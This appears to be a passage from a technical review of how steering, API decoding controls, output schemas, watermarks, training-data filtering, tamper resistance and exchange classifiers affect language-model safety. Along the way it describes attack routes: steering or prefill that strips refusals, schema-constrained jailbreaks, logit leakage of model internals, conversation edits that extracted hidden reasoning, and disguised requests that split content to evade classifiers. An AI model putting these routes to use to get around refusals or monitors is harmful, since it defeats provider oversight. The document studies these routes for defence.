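On Qwen3.5-27B, the original model gave no such answers. The fine-tuned copy gave them to 20% of requests on one benchmark and 29% on the other, while the steered original gave them to 23% and 35%. Across the six models, the steered originals gave such answers to 11% to 58% of requests on the first benchmark and 15% to 62% on the second, always more often than the fine-tuned copies did. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also had broad effects.

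This case is less accidental than the JSON vector because the source data were already bad. A vector that Cao and colleagues built the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers on either benchmark. A developer would run into the problem only through careless or tampered data, or by reusing someone else's vector without knowing where it came from.

The claim that steering is worse than fine-tuning is weakly supported. Two runs on Qwen3.5-27B that appear to use the same settings gave 23% and 34% on the first benchmark, a much larger gap than that between steering and fine-tuning. The benchmarks consist of direct harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether the model has stopped refusing. Emergent misalignment originally meant bad behavior in reply to ordinary open-ended questions, sometimes from models that still refused direct harmful requests.

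### How far the results carry

None of these experiments involved a commercial system. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the three that Xiong and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. The same push would cause fewer harmful answers in a model with stronger safety training, but none of these studies measured how large the push would be on a frontier model.

The size of the effect is uncertain even on the models tested, because automated judges can disagree widely. Xiong and colleagues used two judges. Unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% of a set of harmful requests by the first judge's count and 86% by the second's. Compliance steering reduced refusals by 14 points on the first count and 56 on the second. The audit by Li and colleagues used only one judge and one run per setting.

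The loss of safety also depends on steering strength. Li and colleagues reported their largest changes at the highest strength they tried, in layers chosen because steering worked well there. In later tests by Li and Kasneci, the original vectors raised Qwen 14B's attack success rate by at most 17.5 points under any attack at a strength of 0.5, and by up to 47.7 points at 1.5. A developer who uses the lowest strength that works should therefore see less damage than the largest reported changes.

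### What to test before deployment

Prompting often beat steering in the tests by Cai and colleagues, so it makes sense to check first whether a prompt would work as well. If the vector is still worth having, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is quick to compute. A strongly negative value is a good reason to correct or discard the vector. A value near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe, because vectors with the refusal direction removed still did most of their damage.

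The developer then has to test the model with the vector, at the strength users will get, against the same model without it. The test should include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests, which Goyal and Daumé showed are not enough on their own. The jailbreaks should preferably come from automated tools that can adapt to the steered model's replies. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a vector can make a model refuse too much. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to attack, but it also made them refuse many more harmless requests.

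Ordinary capability tests are unlikely to reveal a safety problem caused by steering. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three small models to change one behavior at a time and measured the effects on many others. Reasoning scores moved by less than 2% on average, but moral judgments, political views, and social behaviors such as sycophancy changed much more. Testing only the targeted behavior can also miss a problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, a vector that reduced one kind of hallucination also left the model partly jailbroken, even when it was applied only to prompts that met a condition.

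The number of test requests also matters. If none of 100 harmful requests gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is a lot for a service with millions of users. Adding a second judge and having a person read a sample of the replies would guard against the kind of disagreement seen on Llama 3. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

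## What can users still control when a provider runs the model?

The symmetry argument assumes access to the decoder, but people who use a model through a provider have only the access that the provider grants. Their software sends the conversation and some settings to the provider's application programming interface (API), which returns a reply. For years those settings covered much of the decoding process, but during 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew many of them from newer models.

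### The settings and what they do

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its older interfaces, still lists most of these controls, with a warning that support differs by model.

Logit bias comes closest to the steering in earlier sections. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 for each token. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's odds by 2.7, and a bias of 5 multiplies them by 148. A bias of 100 practically forces the token, and −100 bans it. But the bias is the same at every position in the reply, and it affects only the tokens the developer lists. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "Unfortunately" 30% and "Sure" 10%. Banning "Sorry" raises "Unfortunately" to 75% and "Sure" to 25%, so the model still refuses three times out of four.

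Temperature and top-p change how consistently a model does what it already tends to do, but they can't favor a token that the developer chooses. A temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. If refusing is 99 times as likely as complying, a temperature of 0.5 raises the ratio to 9,801, and a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, lowers it to about 10. No temperature makes complying more likely than refusing. Top-p only removes unlikely tokens, so a top-p of 0.95 would make the model certain to refuse in this example.

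Prefill is text that the developer writes at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In decoding terms, it is an unlimited bias that changes at each position and gives each token the developer wrote a probability of 1. It is convenient for fixing a format or tone. It also affects safety because the first few tokens largely determine whether a reply will be a refusal, and prefill lets the developer write those tokens.

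A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup, that the developer's software runs when the model calls it. Normally the model can call a tool or answer without one. With a forced tool call, the developer requires the model to call a tool, either any available one or a particular one. The model still fills in the details, such as the name of a city, but it can't answer in prose, where refusals and questions usually appear.

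An output schema describes the format a reply must follow, such as a JSON object with a name and a price. A provider can enforce it by giving zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescaling the rest. If a schema allowed only "good" or "cold" in the soup example, the probability of "hot" would fall to zero, and those of "good" and "cold" would rise to 73.1% and 26.9%.

Developers can also edit earlier turns, because their software often sends the whole conversation with each request. They can change the user's messages, their own instructions, or the model's replies. This is technically prompting, since it changes only the model's input, but it can make the model continue from replies it never gave.

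### What token probabilities reveal

OpenAI's interface can also return the log-probability of each chosen token and of up to 20 likely alternatives. These don't change the reply, but an outsider can learn much more from them than from the reply alone. For example, if rewording a request lowers the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 99%, an outsider can often detect the change from the probabilities for a single reply, while detecting it from the text alone would take hundreds of replies.

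That helps testers as much as it helps attackers looking for a weak point. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 replies, a tester needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it. Token probabilities can show the risk before the failure occurs.

The probabilities also leak information about the model's design. The last step of the computation turns the residual stream into one logit per token. The stream usually has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can vary in only as many independent ways as the stream has numbers. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, the stream is a single number h, and the stored weights are 2, 1 and 0, the logits are always (2h, h, 0). Every set of logits an outsider collects then lies on the same line, which shows that the stream is one number wide and that the first weight is twice the second.

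In 2024, two groups used this property to measure commercial models. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that the stream of GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 4,096 numbers wide. Logit bias made the leak worse because users could change which tokens appeared in the short list of probabilities. OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, but in October 2026 researchers were still reporting a leak through biases.

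An outsider who knows the width of the residual stream, or even the final layer, still can't steer the model without a way to change its activations or logits.

### What providers have removed

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) give dates for their main changes. For Google, a blog post by Schmalbach describes the company's migration guide. (Top-k, a relative of top-p, keeps only the k most likely tokens.)

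| Provider | Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No prefill |
| Anthropic | April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error if temperature, top-p or top-k differs from the default |
| Anthropic | September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | No forced tool calls; for new accounts, an error if a request returns the model's reasoning after an edit to earlier turns |
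| Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | The rule on edits covers all accounts |
| OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No custom temperature or top-p, no token probabilities |
| OpenAI | November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Same limits; the API drops the model's reasoning after edits to earlier turns |
| Google | 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect |

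The restrictions spread to cheaper models over the year. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected custom sampling settings from its launch in June, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected forced tool calls from its launch in September.

OpenAI restricts decoding controls when a model uses reasoning, the hidden text that many recent models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer that setting, but the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that developers can keep these controls on those models by turning reasoning off. Both versions of GPT-6.2 reject "none", so developers can't do this with them.

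It is less clear whether users can still set logit bias. An unofficial reference by mixaill76 lists it among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't list it among the parameters to remove, and the general reference still describes it.

The API also does not always behave as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, apparently with reasoning off. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but three returned a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives at each position. A different user got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Providers should therefore test their own interfaces as an outside user would to find out what outsiders can access.

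Google accepts requests with a custom temperature but ignores the setting. This is riskier for developers than returning an error, because they may not notice that their application has changed. The vendor EvoLink quotes Google as planning to return errors for such parameters in future model generations. Developers report that the newer Gemini models reject prefill.

OpenAI's changelog and Anthropic's release notes give no reason for removing sampling settings, prefill or forced tool calls. The removals limit an attacker, but calling them a defense against jailbreaks would be a guess. Neither company's notices include attack success rates from before and after the removals.

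### Preserved thinking

Anthropic explains its rule on edited conversations, which it calls preserved thinking, in a help article titled *Preserved thinking*. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer's software sends back with the next request. This lets Claude build on its earlier reasoning without the developer being able to read it. According to the article, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it. The company describes such edits as a common technique in illicit distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's output without permission, often through thousands of fake accounts.

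Preserved thinking ties each block of Claude's reasoning to the text that came before it. When a request arrives, the API checks whether the developer's instructions, the list of tools or any message before the block has changed since Claude wrote it. If so, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the affected blocks and let Claude answer without that reasoning.

The technical guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, describes two more limits on where blocks can be used. Each Claude model can read blocks from only some of the others. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read those of the more capable Claude Fable 5.1. Blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. Anthropic says this account restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for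 distillers to carry on from a new account after a ban.

Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 and applied it by default to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. It started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

Preventing distillation and preventing jailbreaks are different goals, though Anthropic connects them by arguing that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The check protects the reasoning but leaves users free to change the rest of the conversation. They can still rewrite the history and send it without the thinking blocks. Developers can even add a turn from another company's model, as long as it comes after Claude's earlier reasoning.

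Ordinary software can also trigger the check. Many programs insert reminders, change the available tools partway through a conversation, or shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. Anthropic offers alternatives to these methods, including a way to summarize older turns while keeping recent ones word for word. Dropping the blocks works as a temporary fix, but Claude may then use many more tokens to redo its reasoning.

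The rule can also penalize careful developers. According to the technical guide, a developer who deletes a password or a malicious instruction from the history should also remove every thinking block after the point where the deleted text first appeared, so the model has to continue without that reasoning.

OpenAI's version is more lenient about errors but covers similar cases. With GPT-6.2, the OpenAI API drops reasoning after edits to earlier turns, some model changes, or a change of user or organization. OpenAI warns that answers may get worse but doesn't say why it drops the reasoning.

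### A watermark as steering with a secret key

Providers have withdrawn some forms of steering from users and added one of their own. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would mark the text they write. Readers can't see the mark, but anyone with the secret key can estimate the likelihood that Claude was involved. Anthropic says it is doing this to comply with the EU AI Act. It applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region.

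The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's version may differ in its details, but the published method chooses each token as follows:

1. The program combines the key with the last few tokens to get a number that looks random. The same key and tokens always give the same number.
2. It uses that number to label every possible next token 0 or 1, with equal chance.
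3. It draws two tokens from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher label. If the labels are equal, it picks one at random.
4. Winners meet in further rounds, each with new labels, until one token remains.

A single round changes the probabilities to:

new p(token) = p(token) × (1 + label − G)

G is the total probability of the tokens labeled 1. Suppose the key labels "good" 1 and the other two soup words 0, so that G is 24.5%. The probability of "good" then rises from 24.5% to 43.0%, while "hot" falls from 66.5% to 50.2% and "cold" from 9.0% to 6.8%. Adding 0.56 to the logit of "good" and subtracting 0.28 from the other two would have the same effect, so this is ordinary logit steering. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* likewise describes software that applies the watermark through a program that processes logits.

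The labels depend on the preceding words. Each token gets a 1 half the time, and G averages one half, so the increases and decreases cancel out over many sets of labels. The key determines the random choices without giving the model a lasting preference for any word.

To detect the mark, someone with the key recalculates the labels and counts how many of the chosen tokens have a 1. In text written without the key, about half do. Suppose every word were a choice between two equally likely options, such as "overcast" and "grey" in Anthropic's example. After one round, the chosen word would have a 1 in 62.5% of cases. In 200 such choices, an average of 125 words would have a 1, compared with 100 in unmarked text, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations. In 20 choices, the averages would be 12.5 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Further rounds add more evidence per word, but the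 mark remains hard to detect in very short passages.

The mark also depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, both draws are nearly always the same word, so the chosen word has the value 1 only 50.5% of the time. Facts, exact code and light proofreading therefore carry little of the mark.

Sampling settings affect the watermark for the same reason. For the soup sentence, a single round gives the chosen word a value of 1 in 62.2% of cases at a temperature of 1, and in 55.9% at 0.5. At the lower temperature, a detector would need more than four times as many such choices to reach the same confidence. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so the key has no effect on the choice.

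Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that still accepts custom sampling settings, may not reliably carry the watermark when temperature, top-p or top-k differs from the default. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A low temperature would weaken the mark by leaving fewer random choices to carry it, but a high temperature should leave more, so something else in how the older model runs may be involved. Models that reject custom settings avoid the problem, but Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for rejecting them, which it began doing four months before it announced the watermark.

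Google DeepMind tested whether the watermark affects quality by applying it to part of its Gemini traffic. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, and neither did raters' side-by-side comparisons. Anthropic also found no effect in its own tests.

To reverse the watermark, a user would need the provider's secret key to know which tokens have a 1 at each position. These labels change with the preceding words, so a fixed logit bias wouldn't help, even where the API allows one. Users can still remove the watermark by rewriting the text. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word.

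A provider can't protect refusals the way it protects a watermark, which can stay hidden because it doesn't change the model's average behavior. Steering toward refusal is useful only if it changes what the model says. The provider can keep the vector or classifier secret, but users learn from the replies which requests it stops, and they can keep rewording them until one gets through.

### What developers lose

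Several of the defenses described earlier, including FUDGE, DExperts and SafeDecoding, depend on token probabilities. OpenAI's interface never returned more than 20 alternatives per position, while FUDGE rates 200, so customers could only approximate these methods, and with GPT-6.2 they can no longer approximate them. A company that wants a hosted model to be more cautious has to change the prompt, add filters, or choose among several complete replies.

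Developers also use token probabilities to estimate how sure a model is of an answer. Losing access to them matters less for a reasoning model, because the probability of the final answer depends on the preceding reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts reason their way to "yes" and the rest to "no", and each attempt then gives its answer with 99% probability. Any single attempt looks almost certain, even though the attempts are split 60 to 40. Asking the model several times and comparing its answers would be a better test.

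Users who can't set the temperature have a harder time getting either varied or repeatable text, though Larsen's tests showed that even greedy decoding didn't make output fully repeatable. Incompatibility between models may be a greater annoyance in practice. In *Model-specific API parameter errors*, a developer on OpenAI's forum complains that code meant to work with several models fails when one of them rejects a parameter that another accepts.

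Some of the lost controls have partial replacements. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends replacing forced tool calls with a strict mode, which guarantees that the details of a call match the schema. The model still decides whether to make the call, so developers have to explain in the prompt when the tool applies. Anthropic and OpenAI also both offer a setting for reasoning effort, and OpenAI has another for answer length. These settings affect replies in ways the provider designed and trained for, whereas a logit bias applies the same arithmetic whatever the provider intended.

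Attackers lose some of the same tools, but they can still reword a request and try again, or use an older model that accepts more settings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who download an open-weight model keep every control.

### Output schemas remain

Output schemas, by contrast, have become more widely available. Anthropic introduced them in a test version in November 2025 and made them generally available for three models in January 2026, a week before it dropped prefill from Opus 4.6. It now recommends them, or strict tool use, to developers who relied on forced tool calls for valid JSON. OpenAI also supports them in the GPT-6 family, and its older interface lets developers write a grammar that a tool's input must follow.

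With a schema, users can still partly control how a reply begins, as they used to with prefill. If every reply must be a JSON object, the model has to open with a bracket and cannot begin with "Sorry". Xiong and colleagues tested a JSON steering vector that made brackets more likely without requiring them, and it still weakened refusals in Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Output Constraints as Attack Surface*, showed that format constraints can also get harmful answers from safety-trained models, including commercial ones.

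A model can refuse inside a JSON object if the schema allows free text in one of the fields, but not if every field is a choice from a fixed list and no option means "I won't answer". A developer can fix this by adding such an option, which also lets the model report that a harmless question has no valid answer.

The provider can't rely on every developer to do that, especially a hostile one, so it needs a way to refuse requests or stop replies regardless of the schema. OpenAI has a separate field for refusals in the model's messages, and classifiers that a provider runs alongside the model can stop a reply in any format. The separate field helps only if the model can still decide to refuse before the schema starts to restrict its tokens. Safety tests therefore need to include requests with schemas attached, since a model that reliably refuses in prose may not refuse when it has to follow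 a schema.

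## What defense remains when the weights are public?

A provider can ignore a custom temperature or stop a reply because every request passes through its computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't change or recall their copies.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Most of the defenses described so far are separate from the language model. FUDGE's classifier is a second model, AlphaSteer's matrices are extra files, and another program applies them during decoding. A developer can publish all of this alongside the weights and recommend it, but the model runs without it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of an open-weight model can simply remove a safety classifier that surrounds it.

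Moving a safeguard into the weights doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A developer could store a fixed steering vector as a constant that one layer always adds to the residual stream, so the steering works without extra software. But the user could edit the file that contains the constant.

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found that grammar-constrained decoding can lead safety-trained models to write malicious code. This technique works like the output schemas in the last section, but can enforce the rules of a whole programming language. They assume that a developer can't control the settings people use when they run a model locally, so their defense changes the weights. It trains the model to write harmless, unrelated code when it can't refuse in words.

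Zhang and colleagues also rule out filters for models that a company hosts, because filters add delay. This argument is less convincing, since a host can decide that the delay is worth it, and defenses such as SafeDecoding add very little delay.

### One model, two defenders

Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls how the model runs, but an organization that hosts it for other people does. Suppose a hospital runs Llama 3.1 8B on its own servers as an assistant for its staff, while a private user downloads the same weights to a home computer.

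The hospital's staff reach the model through a web page that accepts only text. The hospital writes the instructions that open each conversation, sets the temperature, and decides whether to allow prefill or output schemas. It can also steer, filter and record every reply. For example, it could add AlphaSteer, which nearly doubled the share of attacks that this model stopped in tests by Sheng and colleagues. AlphaSteer does nothing on the home computer unless the private user installs it, and that user could just as easily steer the model toward compliance.

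The hospital is therefore a provider, even though it didn't train the model. But it can lose that advantage through careless configuration. Popular programs for serving open-weight models, such as vLLM and SGLang, include grammar-constrained decoding. If the hospital lets staff send requests directly to such a program, it may give them far more control than the web page does. Anyone who can copy the model files from the server has as much control as the private user.

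The hospital's safeguards cover only its own service. They can stop the assistant from recommending a dangerous dose to a nurse, but an employee who wants help with a weapon can run the same public weights at home without them. Only a change made to the weights before release could affect both users.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training is in the weights, but Maiwald and colleagues write that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo it at negligible cost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, explains that refusals and input filters are plausible safeguards only where people use a model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

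The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents had too few to raise concern and stayed in the training data.

The strictest filter discarded all the rest. A milder one, used only for the last 50 billion tokens, passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier that put the harmless ones back. This cut the share of documents discarded in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

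O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original test was easy to game because always picking the longest of the four answers got 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't lower scores on unrelated subjects.

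The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much as models protected only after pretraining could resist. One of those later protections was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

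Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning facts but not general behavior. Other researchers who removed toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory technique, but not to be abusive or try to help with a crime. A filter for dangerous biology would therefore do little to prevent harassment or scams.

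### Why missing knowledge changes the argument

The symmetry argument fails when the model lacks the knowledge for a harmful answer, because steering only multiplies probabilities.

Suppose a correct answer depends on five facts, and each has 50 plausible options. A model that has learned the facts gets each one right 90% of the time, and so gets all five right 59% of the time. A model that has to guess gets all five right about once in 312 million tries. Now suppose both models refuse such requests 99% of the time, and an attacker removes every refusal by steering. The chance of a correct answer rises a hundredfold in each case:

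| Model | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts | 0.6% | 59% |
| Has to guess | 1 in 31 billion | 1 in 312 million |

The attacker could try to steer the second model toward the right facts, but a guide can do that only if it scores them above the wrong ones. To raise the chance of a correct answer to 50%, the guide's log-ratio would have to be about 19.6, compared with 2 for the refusal guide in the earlier examples. Whoever built such a guide would already need to know the answer. Another model that had learned the facts could serve as the guide, but then the attacker could ask that model directly.

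In practice, a model trained on filtered data is less ignorant than this, because it still learns related science from the remaining documents and can use it to guess. If that knowledge narrowed each choice from 50 options to three, the model would guess all five facts correctly once in 243 tries on average. A more capable model could probably narrow the options further, so a filter that works on a small model might be less effective on a large one that reasons well.

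### When the facts are in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but the model can still use facts given in its prompt. If someone pastes in a document that states all five facts, the second model can answer from the document.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt.

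They argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger in such cases, because the person could search directly. That is reasonable when one page contains the answer, as in their test. The argument is less convincing when the facts are scattered over dozens of papers and the person lacks the skill to combine them, a case they didn't test.

This weakness can be useful to an organization that hosts a model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. The hospital could run a filtered model for all its staff and let only its infectious disease specialists search the restricted papers. But the private user can connect the same model to any documents they can find.

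### Relearning what the filter removed

Fine-tuning can also supply missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues' tests used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used to train the models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than the computing, since the documents and test questions they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000.

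The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied offer less of that protection because the missing data are easier to get. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and the sequences came from a public database. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins, more so in larger models, but stayed about the same on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model.

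Two other methods are meant to slow relearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi also use the documents that a filter discards. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on discarded text, to make that text less likely.

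They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
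| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training tokens. With longer fine-tuning, the largest model with suppression did no better on medical questions than the one with token filtering. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve.

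It isn't clear whether filtering alone lasts longer in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more fine-tuning data to recover, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests the number of tokens needed fell slightly as the models grew. None of these experiments tested models above 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the most capable open-weight models.

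### Making fine-tuning fail

Tamper-resistant training leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make fine-tuning attacks fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two versions.

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Each round of training fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how strongly the copy still favors refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would refuse more often. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

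SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. A gradient lists how much an error would grow if each weight increased slightly, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (2, 1) for harmful text and (−2, −1) for harmless text. A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 on harmful text changes the weights by −0.2 and −0.1. This lowers the error on harmful text by 0.5 but raises it on harmless text by the same amount, so an attacker who continues ends up with a model that is bad at everything.

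Both methods assume the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks on the running model, with no fine-tuning, still got harmful answers from models protected by either method. They explain that a pretrained model already contains much of the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only has to get past the refusals. Resisting steering while the model runs is a separate problem, and neither method trains the model for it.

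Kuo and colleagues also found that these safeguards generally made models worse at following harmless instructions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's text less fluent.

Numbers from different studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because researchers use different attacks, assumptions and measures. A claim that a model withstands fine-tuning therefore means little without details of how much fine-tuning the researchers tried and on what data.

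### How far open models trail

The best open-weight models are now months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a common index on December 3, 2026. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap in early 2026 at four months.

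How far open models lag depends on the skill and the test. In computer security, the gap was 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public test scores may make open models look closer than they are.

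If these gaps persist, a skill that a provider guards with filters today may be available without them within a year, perhaps much sooner. A developer that plans to publish a model can stage the release, for example by hosting the model first, watching how people use it, and then deciding whether to release the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists staged release among the subjects that need more research. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights. The developer could then delete that part from the public version and host the complete model for trusted users.

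These measures protect only the model that receives them. An attacker can choose any open-weight model, so one capable model that still has the dangerous knowledge is enough to get around the filters on the others.

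## Does the provider gain from watching the whole exchange?

Instead of steering a model, a provider that hosts it can leave the token probabilities alone, watch each conversation for signs of harm, and stop the reply if it finds any. Users whose conversations raise no alarm get the model's unaltered text, so they avoid the loss of quality that comes from steering every reply. The provider also has more to work with than any outsider, because it has the full conversation, the model's activations at every token, and detectors that it doesn't have to publish.

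A provider can use a guide, such as FUDGE's classifier, as a detector. The provider compares the classifier's score with a threshold instead of adding it to the logits, and acts only once the score crosses that threshold.

### Reading both sides together

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with, and generated training examples from it. One classifier checked the prompt and another the reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

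Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the successor in stages and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern is universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a subject rather than just one.

Checking prompts and replies separately allowed attackers to pass both checks by spreading a request through harmless-looking material and having the model disguise its answer. Such tricks also make the model less accurate. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

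The exchange classifier closes this gap by reading the prompt and reply together. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply against the prompt in small batches of tokens as the model writes. If the prompt defines a code word, the classifier can recognize its meaning in a reply that would look harmless alone. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, now read the replies.

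### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes on anything suspicious. A false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the provider can set the threshold low. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

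The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit per exchange and reads a tenth of exchanges, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. Newer models and better engineering cut the total to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of what remained, because it still had to read everything.

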